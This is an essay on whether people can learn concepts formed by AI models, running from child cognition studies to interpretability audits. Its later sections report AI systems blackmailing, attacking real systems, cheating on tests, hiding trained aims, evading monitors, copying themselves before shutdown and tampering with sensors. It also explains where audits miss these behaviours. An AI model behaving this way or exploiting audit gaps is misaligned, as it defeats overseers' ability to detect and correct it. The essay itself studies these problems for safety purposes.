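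Her main example is counting. American middle-class children can recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but at first "one, two, three, four" means little more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means first, "two" seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". At each stage, they take the larger words to mean roughly "some". Eventually they notice that each next word on the list goes with one more thing in the set, and so learn what the remaining words mean. The whole process takes a year and a half to two years after they can recite the list.

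Older children go through something similar with density. Many start with a single idea of heaviness that mixes weight and density, and are confident that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. From "density equals weight divided by volume", such a child learns only that something equals something else divided by a third thing. A curriculum that Carey describes starts by pointing out that if one grain of rice weighs nothing, fifty grains should weigh nothing too, but they don't. It then uses drawings in which boxes stand for volume, the dots inside them for weight, and dots per box for density. An object with 4 boxes and 8 dots is the same size as one with 4 boxes and 20 dots, but weighs less because it has 2 dots per box instead of 5.

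Scientists can do this without a teacher, but it takes them longer. Kepler supposed that the sun moved the planets by some force, which he named *vis motrix* before he knew what it was. He filled in the details over years by comparing it with light and magnetism, and the idea was a precursor of Newton's gravity. Bombelli's √−1 also fits Carey's account well, since he gave rules for calculating with it long before anyone knew what it meant.

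Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children learn whole numbers the way Carey describes, and thinks language and symbols may help in other ways. Even if Spelke is right, the history of √−1 shows that people can use a symbol correctly before they understand it.

Even after generations of teaching, not everyone learns a concept. According to Carey, half of the college-bound students who take the SAT, an American admissions exam, do not understand fractions and decimals. When people say that humanity has grasped a concept, they often mean that a trained minority has.

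### The old concept stays

People who learn a scientific concept seem to keep the intuitive one it contradicts. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. For half the statements, such as "rocks are composed of matter" (true) and "numbers are composed of matter" (false), science and early intuition agreed on the answer. For the other half, they disagreed. "Air is composed of matter" is true but seems false to a child, and "fire is composed of matter" was meant to be false but seem true.

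The students were less accurate on the statements that contradict intuition in all ten topics, with an average score of 63% compared with 84%. They were also slower in all ten, although in two the difference was too small to be statistically significant. These are six of the topics:

| Topic | Correct when science fits intuition | Correct when science contradicts it | Extra time for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
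| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 seconds |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 seconds |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 seconds |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 seconds |

Guessing would score 50%, so many students had probably never learned the relevant science in evolution and mechanics. The lag is better evidence than the errors, and it was significant in nine of the ten topics when Shtulman and Valcarcel looked only at correct answers. They also report a longer lag for topics that people learn late, such as evolution, but the times they list for each topic give those topics a shorter average lag (0.30 seconds, compared with 0.38 for the others), so that finding is doubtful.

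The students may have been slower only because they had learned the counterintuitive facts less well, without any competition from an older idea. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* considers this explanation and describes a larger version of the experiment, in which 150 students took almost half a second longer on the counterintuitive statements. The students with the best scores were especially slow on these, the opposite of what we would expect from weak learning. But the statements themselves could cause some of the delay. A flame is mostly hot gas, for example, so a careful student might hesitate over whether fire is matter.

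The lag also persists into later life. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, compared 104 students with 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The older adults were as accurate as the students but had a longer lag, and the lag also appeared in the ten science professors among them. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that these professors were judging statements from many fields besides their own, so the result offers little evidence about how scientists think within their speciality.

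Shtulman and Young also tried to remove the conflict by giving 138 students a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. The students became more accurate on counterintuitive statements but no faster. Brain-imaging studies fit this pattern, since areas associated with detecting errors and holding back responses are more active when people answer such questions correctly. The old idea probably survives partly because people can still usefully treat air as empty space for most everyday purposes.

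Someone who learned a model's concept might therefore have to keep resisting the most similar familiar concept, and might slip back to the familiar one when hurried. A test of understanding that gave people plenty of time would not detect this.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that models have and people lack. One of their examples is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and may reflect a general idea that nobody has yet identified. They argue that a new word would let people refer to such an idea briefly and combine it with other words, as "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". New words are also a good remedy for labels that make an unfamiliar feature look familiar, because they would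 discourage people from assuming that a neuron that tracks something like sentiment tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment.

They also tried teaching a model new words. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that stands for it, until prompts containing the word produced the kind of answer they wanted. In one experiment, Google's Gemma rated its own answers, and they trained a word on the best and worst. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The good answers tended to be effusive, and Gemma refused a request for a bad tiramisu recipe. People could learn a little about Gemma's preferences by reading these answers.

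In follow-up experiments, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts and asked the model what they meant. They then replaced each word with the model's description, or with a synonym it suggested, to see whether the answers changed in the same way. A score of 100% means that the answers matched the training examples as closely as possible on the measure used, and 0% means that nothing changed:

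| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the synonyms worked for models but would mean nothing to people. In an earlier, informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut a different Google model's typical answer from 37 sentences to 4.

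Computer programs and another model did the scoring, not people, and another model also wrote the final descriptions from Gemma's answers. An 83% score therefore means that models could pass the concept to one another in English. Most of the concepts were human ones that the researchers had chosen. The closest to a machine concept was an answer to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. After training on a word for it, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained a few examples instead.

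In Carey's terms, the new word is a placeholder. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and say that new words work best for concepts just beyond what a learner already knows. The experiments gave the word content for the model, but people would still need something like the boxes and dots to understand it.

### What the precedent can support

A person formed each of these concepts before anyone taught it to others, so the only doubt was how many other people could follow Bombelli, Kepler or Heisenberg. When a concept first appears in a neural network, nobody can be sure in the same way that a person could form it at all.

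The history of science also includes only the concepts that people managed to form. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Similarly, the history would include only successes whether people could reach every useful concept or only one in ten. It is good evidence that an idea can seem absurd for centuries and later become ordinary, but almost no evidence about how many ideas nobody has managed to form.

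People learning from a model might be better placed than the pioneers in one respect. Kepler had to invent his placeholder and then find out whether it was worth filling in. Someone learning from a model would be more like a child learning to count, since the concept would already exist and the model could supply as many examples as the learner wanted. But children learn from adults who share their kind of mind and can usually tell what has confused them. The closest precedent is AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters, though these covered only concepts chosen as teachable.

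When people fail to grasp a concept, the questions they can't answer are some evidence of the failure. Physicists discovered in 1986 that certain ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, and they still don't agree on why. The missing idea may be hard for people to form, or someone may soon find it. If a model could reliably predict which new materials would behave this way, that would be good reason to think it had a useful concept that people lacked. Researchers could then try to teach the concept to physicists, and if the physicists couldn't learn it, the failure would finally be documented.

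## What learning from a model requires if its concepts are hard to grasp

Physicists who failed to learn a model's concept could still use the model to choose which materials to make. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts that a network can be useful when nobody can explain its predictions, but argues that accurate prediction is not enough for deep scientific understanding. Olah's microscope was an attempt to provide that understanding by giving people the knowledge inside the model. How far this can work depends on whether the model's concepts are unnamed, oversized or closed.

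### An enzyme for a hot wash

Suppose a detergent company has a network that predicts, from an enzyme's amino acid sequence, whether the enzyme will keep working at 60 °C. The network is right 95% of the time, while biochemists using everything they know are right 70% of the time. Researchers trace most of the difference in accuracy to a single feature in the network, and the biochemists want to know what it tracks.

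The concept might not have a name. Perhaps the feature tracks a way that two distant loops of the enzyme hold each other in place, which biochemists have missed because it takes several forms that look unrelated. They could learn it from sorted examples. They could then recognise it in enzymes unlike any in the network's training data, look for it in old results, and use what they already know about loops to guess whether it would also help an enzyme survive in acid. The main drawback is the time it takes to teach.

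That time may be modest for experts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the AlphaZero paper, give each grandmaster's results. Before the lessons, the players solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and tried new ones. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

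| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 25% to 46% after seeing only four examples of each concept, although the fourth player gained only one puzzle. One lesson, on using an advantage in space when behind in material, seems to have failed, since the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples. They also noticed that after the lessons, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

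Finding something to teach may take more work than teaching it. One step kept only concepts that another network could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test of novelty then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000. Some of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so a discarded concept was not necessarily too hard for people to understand.

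The enzyme concept might instead be oversized. Suppose all the enzymes are 300 amino acids long, and the feature adds up a contribution from each of the 44,850 pairs of positions. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so each pair has 400 possible contributions, and the full table has about 18 million entries. Suppose also that the entries have no pattern that would shorten the table. A biochemist can understand any one entry, and a computer can add up the 44,850 that apply to a particular enzyme.

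She could use this table to choose an enzyme. Changing one amino acid affects only the 299 pairs that include it, so she could check the effect by hand with 598 lookups, which would take about 100 minutes at ten seconds each. A program could also list the 20 pairs that weaken an enzyme most. But the table would not give her any ideas about enzymes that she could use to explain its entries or to predict the effect of a change without looking it up.

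If the concept is closed, no lesson can give the biochemists any idea of what the feature tracks. They could still measure the feature, rank a million candidate enzymes by it and make the top hundred. The learned map of smells that Pierucci and colleagues describe is useful in a similar way, because it predicts receptor, neuron and behavioural responses in distantly related animals.

This kind of measurement is useful, but the biochemists could not reason with it. If the company changed its detergent, they would have to test whether the feature was still a good guide. They would have some reason to keep trying to explain the feature, because people might still be able to understand it.

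### What a rough grasp is worth

The biochemists might understand the concept only roughly, for example through a rule of thumb that reproduces many of the network's predictions. Whether the rule improves on what they knew before depends on how closely it matches the network and how much more accurate the network was than they were.

Let m be the network's accuracy, h the accuracy of existing human knowledge, and a the share of enzymes on which the rule gives the same yes-or-no answer as the network. Suppose the rule is equally likely to depart from the network where the network is right and where it is wrong. The rule's accuracy is then am + (1 − a)(1 − m), which is greater than h when

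a > (h + m − 1)/(2m − 1)

In the worst case, the rule departs from the network only where the network is right. Its accuracy is then m − (1 − a), so a has to be above 1 − (m − h). For a network that is right 95% of the time, these are the levels of agreement that the rule has to exceed:

| Accuracy of existing knowledge | Agreement needed if departures are spread evenly | Agreement needed in the worst case |
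|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 65% |
| 70% | 72% | 75% |
| 80% | 83% | 85% |
| 90% | 94% | 95% |

The biochemists were already right 70% of the time, so their rule could differ from the network on almost a quarter of enzymes and still be an improvement. In a field where people were already right 90% of the time, a rule that differed from the network on 6% of cases would be no better than what they had. So a rough grasp of a model's concepts is most useful where people know little.

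The network is more accurate than any of these rules, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants a prediction. A rule is useful for things the network doesn't do, such as suggesting why an experiment failed or what to try on a different kind of molecule.

Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of exactly the part that made the model superhuman. Suppose existing rules are right about 950 of 1,000 enzymes and the network is right about all of them. The other 50 are enzymes that the rules reject but that work well, and they are the main reason to study the network. Researchers write two simplified explanations of what it does:

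| | Right about the 950 | Right about the 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Explanation A | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Explanation B | 930 | 20 | 950 |

Both explanations agree with the network 95% of the time, but A only repeats what biochemists already knew, while B leads them to 20 good enzymes that they would have missed. Suppose the existing rules reject 600 enzymes, and B's 20 new mistakes are all bad enzymes that the rules correctly rejected. If the biochemists tested the 40 rejected enzymes that B accepts, half would work, compared with only about 8% if they tested rejected enzymes at random.

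Easy-to-read explanations may often be like A, because leaving out rare and complicated cases makes an explanation shorter. B's mistakes do little harm because a laboratory test catches them. They would matter much more in deciding which patients could safely take a drug. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

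Researchers can estimate how much accuracy they lose by using only familiar concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes a model that estimates a set of known concepts from a network's activations, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. This model may be less accurate than an unrestricted one when the outcome depends strongly on concepts outside the set. The gap in accuracy is only a rough measure of what the known concepts miss, because the model combines them in a weighted sum, and some of the gap could come from more complicated interactions among them.

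### An overseer with AI assistants

So far the biochemists have had to understand the network mostly by themselves. Hubinger's suggestion in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* was that people with AI assistants might go on understanding stronger models. He thinks it plausible that interpretability would then keep rising or at least level off at a high level. He doesn't develop the idea there, but for the enzymes it might work like this:

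1. A biochemist asks why one enzyme survives heat and a similar one does not.
2. An AI assistant splits this into smaller questions, such as which features differ between the two enzymes and what each feature responds to.
3. Copies of the assistant each examine one part of the network and write a report.
4. The assistant combines the reports into an answer short enough to read.
5. The biochemist asks further questions, checks some of the reports and tests the answer's predictions in the laboratory.

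Biologists already use AI systems for something like the third step. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion weights. GPT-5 agents described each of the autoencoder's 16,384 features. Of these, 16,113 belong to eleven categories that biologists would recognise, such as structural motifs and the sites where other molecules bind. That leaves at most 271 for less familiar concepts, although, as with other automated labels, the agents may have described unfamiliar concepts in the nearest familiar terms.

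A biochemist who used assistants in this way would have to trust the individual reports. If an answer depends on 100 reports, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. She could check a sample, but only of reports about things she understands. Copies of one assistant would also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence.

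She would also have to trust the summary, since the assistant might leave out the 50 surprising enzymes to make its answer clearer. If its developers trained it to write explanations that people rate highly, it might learn to make people feel they understand when they don't. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about the model whose features they were worst at locating.

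She would also need the assistant to cooperate. Kim and colleagues accept that learning from a model through conversation depends on its cooperation. They also accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, and may be the wrong method if the model is successfully deceptive. They suggest changing parts of the model while it explains itself and checking whether its explanations fit the effects, then asking it for a written report at the end that other people could check and criticise.

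Researchers could test an assistant by hiding something in a network for it to find. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher then tries to find the change using only interpretability tools. The biochemists could similarly train a false rule about enzymes into a copy of their network and see whether the assistant reports it. Success would be good evidence that the assistant can find rules people can state, but weak evidence that it can find concepts they can't, because nobody would know how to hide one.

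Even if an assistant passed every test, it might understand the network while the biochemist still didn't. To find out whether she does, someone could take the assistant away and ask her to predict how new enzymes will behave. If she does well, the assistant has taught her an unnamed concept. If she does no better than before, it has only given her answers, which she could have got from the original network. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what "we" understand about how they do it. If "we" means people, an assistant's understanding narrows the gap only when a person comes to share some of it.

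Hubinger's suggestion is most convincing for unnamed and oversized concepts. Assistants could write better lessons, search for a short rule behind a long table, and answer questions about any part of it. They could not teach a closed concept. An assistant that grasped one would have a concept that no person could understand, so people would face the same problem with the assistant.

### Divided expertise

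One reply is that scientists already rely on knowledge they don't have themselves. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson has more than 5,000 authors, and it is very unlikely that any of them could explain all of it. Olah had a similar hope for interpretability, that researchers could turn a network into code people could understand, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers divide up the work of maintaining the kernel, so it doesn't matter much that nobody keeps all of it in mind.

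Using a model as a microscope already calls for a division of labour. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), most scientists currently can't do it because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject, and few people have all three. The paper says this may change as interpretability becomes more automated, which would mean relying more on AI assistants.

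Specialists can divide up a concept that is too large for one person if its parts make sense separately. If an enzyme's behaviour came from 50 mechanisms that each took a year to master, 50 specialists could cover them all. Dividing the work would help less with the table of pairs, because the result depends on all 44,850 contributions and a computer would still have to add them up.

The reply is weaker when the specialist is an AI assistant. When a physicist relies on a colleague's analysis of a detector, other people can learn what the colleague knows, find mistakes in the analysis and take over when the colleague retires. If the concept is closed, nobody could do any of this without relying on another AI system.

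This probably doesn't matter to a company that only wants a better detergent, if the assistant has a good enough record and conditions stay close to those the record comes from. But the company could have got the same benefit from the network's predictions without looking inside the network. Microscope use was supposed to give people knowledge they could apply to new problems themselves.

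## Whether safety requires understanding only the safety-relevant concepts

Someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous may have less to learn than someone who wants its knowledge. The biochemists needed the concept that made their network accurate. An overseer could do without it if she could tell whether a model was lying to her or planning to hurt someone. The argument that this would be enough has three premises:

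1. People can describe the dangers they care about in human terms, such as deception, harm and seizing power.
2. A capable model represents these things in a form that researchers can find.
3. Finding them is enough, even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

If all three are true, people could check that a model was safe even if it contained any number of oversized or closed concepts. Language models probably represent these dangers, since they learn from human writing, which often describes lies, threats and struggles for power. But a model can have a concept of deception without using it when it deceives someone.

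### Whether human words match the causes of behaviour

Pierucci and colleagues accept that words such as "deceptive" and "self-preserving" can describe what a model does, but they doubt that these words always match the internal variables that cause the behavior. Suppose an AI agent copies its files to another computer shortly before its operators shut it down. Most people would call this self-preservation. But the internal variable that triggers the copying may depend on how much work is unfinished and how soon the agent will lose its tools. The agent would then do nothing before a shutdown if it had finished its work, and it would copy itself if someone revoked its password while work remained. Researchers who found a feature for self-preservation and switched it off might change what the agent wrote about survival without stopping the copying.

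Anyone can understand that quantity once someone points it out. Pierucci and colleagues are more worried about variables that combine oversight, the future, the available tools and uncertainty in a way that has no short human description. They give no example from a real model. Their evidence is that a summary can describe behaviour well without identifying its causes. They cite a study in which language models' choices fitted fairly consistent preferences, and point out that this does not show that the models represent anything like self-interest.

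Pierucci and colleagues also describe incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulated environment with no internet access, but a set-up mistake let the models reach real companies' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that an alien concept was responsible, but the case shows that even an ordinary question, such as whether a model thought its environment was real, may have no simple answer.

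This objection only slightly weakens the premise that people can describe the dangers. An attack on a company's computers, for example, is easy to describe, whatever caused it. The objection casts more doubt on whether people could prevent the attack by finding a familiar concept inside the model and monitoring it.

### What audits found in 2026

Anthropic's researchers have tried to do this with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, and with written descriptions of activations. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's readings included "leverage", "threat" and "survival". They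 also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as a test.

To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words from the model's activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal:

| | Nothing removed | Words about testing removed |
|---|---|---|
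| Model wrote that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered runs would be less than one in 8,000. Recognising the test was therefore probably one reason the model behaved well. It was not the only reason, because the model still refused in the large majority of altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

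In that scenario the model usually wrote that it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in which a model recognised a test without mentioning it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixteen different evaluations, picked 50 random tokens from each response and produced a written description of the activation at each. They counted a response as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On ten evaluations, more than 5% of responses met this standard, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

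The 5% threshold is low. In ordinary coding sessions, the same method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), and with so few transcripts, the true background rate could be as high as about 14%. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the mistakes were understandable. A rate barely above 5% on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of hidden recognition.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how likely the model was to think it was being tested. When the researchers pushed its activations towards recognising a test, the measure rose on all six evaluations, and it fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it the same on all eleven evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method detects unspoken recognition of tests, but they don't claim that a score of 20%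 means the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

The researchers also examined models trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, made its answer begin with "I", and counted how often words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's ten strongest readings. These words were common in the misbehaving model and almost absent from a normal version. But they were already common at an earlier stage, when the model had been trained on invented documents about cheating but not yet rewarded for it. The readings may therefore reflect those documents as well as the model's tendency to cheat.

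Researchers trained another model on text about an invented Oxford study. According to the study, the systems that score models' answers during training share 52 odd preferences, including one for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to cater to 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings even when the question was unrelated, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared for a comparison model.

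In a more demanding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a model with the same hidden aim and find the underlying cause of its odd behaviour. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found it without seeing the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Giving agents a sparse autoencoder instead did not reliably help.

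These results support the premise that researchers can find dangerous concepts, at least when the concepts have ordinary names. Researchers chose the hidden aims, could state each one in a sentence, and taught them partly through English documents. Some results came from models that had not been trained to misbehave. For example, when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and made one up, "fake" appeared in the readings before the model had written anything that suggested deception. But the researchers selected that case, so it doesn't show how often the lens would detect such behaviour.

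Dangerous concepts may also be harder to find in later models. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using the representations the lens can read, much as it can track the length of a line without them. Training models to cooperate with one another could also make their messages harder for people to understand. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began in a human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task.

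### The diamond and the camera

Even if people have a concept for every danger, a capable model could pursue a dangerous plan that nobody can understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of locks, sensors and other devices. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

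People can't follow many of these sequences. One might replace the diamond with a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would look as good as if the diamond were safe. More cameras might help, but a system that can plan around one may be able to plan around ten.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the overseers would not need to understand the plan if they could ask about its outcome. The question "Is the diamond still in the room?" has a simple answer, even if the plan is an oversized concept or depends on a closed one. The system probably has the information to answer, because it needed that information to predict what the camera would show after someone tampered with it. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting an honest answer "eliciting latent knowledge".

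An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the system that uses its internal calculations to answer questions. People would train the reporter on cases they could judge and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator gives the system's own view of where the diamond is. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer:

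| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the camera | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| The diamond leaves the room after the system corrupts the camera's memory, using physics that nobody knows | The diamond | No | Yes |

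People can judge all of these except the last, so their feedback cannot distinguish between the two reporters. If people make predictable mistakes, their feedback favours the simulator. For example, if they mark 1,000 answers and are wrong about ten, a simulator that copies their mistakes scores 1,000, while a completely accurate translator scores 990.

AI assistants could teach the overseers more physics so that they could judge more cases, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough. Ordinary training may discover a useful regularity with much less computing power than it would take to produce an explanation people can follow. The system could then base its tampering on something that even well-taught overseers don't know.

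Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this problem. Suppose that whoever marks the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that uses only the system's behaviour, and does not favour some equally capable systems over others, may then produce a simulator instead of an honest system. The proof does not estimate how likely this is. It also does not cover methods that look inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback. If researchers could find the system's own representation of the diamond's location, they would not have to rely on a reporter's honesty.

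Whether they could find it depends on how the system represents the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that tracks what is at every point in space. It has no concept of "in the room", but a short program could check whether any point inside the room contains the diamond. The translation is easy even though the system's concepts are unlike ours. In the worst case, the most accurate way to predict the video would use nothing that corresponds to diamonds or rooms.

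They compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe. Scientists might take thousands of years to write such code, but far less time to work out which parts correspond to familiar objects, because the right match might be obvious once they saw it. This is only an intuition. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the people and the system use the same variables, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that does not exist in one's picture of the world. Diamonds give more reason for optimism than many other things, because solid objects are among the best candidates for Wentworth's natural abstractions.

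Overseers also have to think of the right question. The system could keep the diamond safe but lock a guard in the room with it, and overseers who asked only about the diamond could miss this. They could ask whether anything had happened that they would object to if they knew about it, but the answer would depend on how well the system understood what they would object to. Christiano and colleagues deliberately focus on simple questions with unambiguous answers. A reliable way to answer those would still be very valuable, since overseers could ask thousands of them about each plan.

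### Testing a feature that nobody can interpret

Another reply is that researchers can deal with a dangerous representation they can locate, even if they don't understand it. Pierucci and colleagues count a structure as a candidate alien concept only if researchers can find it repeatedly, changing it changes what the model does, and attempts to label it give weak or inconsistent answers.

Suppose a feature in a coding agent turns up reliably, but its label changes from "endings" to "file paths" to "regret" each time someone labels it. Researchers amplify it on 100 tasks and count how often the agent deletes the record of what it has done. Any large disturbance might make the agent behave oddly, so they also amplify a random direction by the same amount on 100 matched tasks:

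| Change to the activations | Tasks | Agent deleted its record |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify the feature | 100 | 20 |
| Amplify a random direction | 100 | 5 |

Pierucci and colleagues suggest using a Bayes factor to measure the strength of such evidence. Here it is the probability of these results if the feature has an effect of its own, divided by their probability if both changes have the same effect. If every rate of deletion seemed equally likely beforehand, the factor is about 22, which is fairly strong evidence about a feature chosen in advance. But if the researchers found the feature by searching a large dictionary, and only one feature in a thousand has a real effect of this kind, the chance that this one does is still only about 2%. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure beforehand, then searching on one set of data and testing on another.

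If the effect held up, the researchers could set an alarm to go off when the feature was active, or suppress it and check that the agent kept its records. Locating a representation can therefore be useful even if nobody can interpret it. But the researchers would still not know what else the feature did. Suppressing it might stop the agent from deleting records but also make it overlook security problems, and nobody would know to look for this. The feature could also matter in a situation unlike any of the 100 tasks. The test also requires an outcome that people can recognise and measure, so it still depends on the premise that they can describe the dangers.

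### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing might mean that the model has no dangerous aim, or only that the audit could not detect it. The 2026 audits missed several things that researchers knew were there:

- In a blackmail test of Opus 4.6, descriptions of 50 random tokens found recognition of the test less often than the model mentioned it in writing.
- Descriptions from a later layer of the model with the hidden aim mentioned some of its odd preferences, but not the idea that connected them.
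- The lens found no sign of deception in the model that cheated on coding when the requests had nothing to do with coding.

Sampling partly explains the miss in the blackmail test. If a response has 5,000 tokens and the model's remark about being tested takes up 20 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens has only an 18% chance of including any part of the remark. But even descriptions of tokens next to the remark did not mention a test. Describing every token would be slow, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

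These were failures to detect concepts that the researchers could name and were looking for. An audit may also fail because it does not cover the relevant concept. Suppose that 10% of models of some kind have a dangerous aim. An audit raises an alarm for 90% of the aims that work through concepts it covers. For all other aims, it raises an alarm as often as it would for a harmless model, which is 5% of the time. The value of a clean result then depends on how many dangerous aims work through concepts the audit covers:

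| Share of dangerous aims that the audit covers | Chance of a dangerous aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| All | 1.2% |
| 80% | 3.1% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| None | 10% |

A clean audit reduces the risk to about an eighth of what it was if the audit covers every harmful aim a model might have, but by less than half if it covers only half of them. Nobody knows what share audits actually cover. Researchers can measure how often an audit detects the aims it covers by testing it on models trained to misbehave, but they can only plant aims that they can describe.

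Written descriptions of activations widen the search somewhat, because they don't start from a list of dangers. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to the user as Russian long before the model replied, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask about this. However, the descriptions could reveal the problem only because a few paragraphs of English could express it.

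The test for uninterpreted features could help estimate the missing share. Researchers could randomly sample the features that make a model more likely to cause harm, without first checking whether anyone can label them, and then count how many no one manages to label. If almost all of them had accurate human descriptions, a clean audit that covered those descriptions would be much more reassuring.
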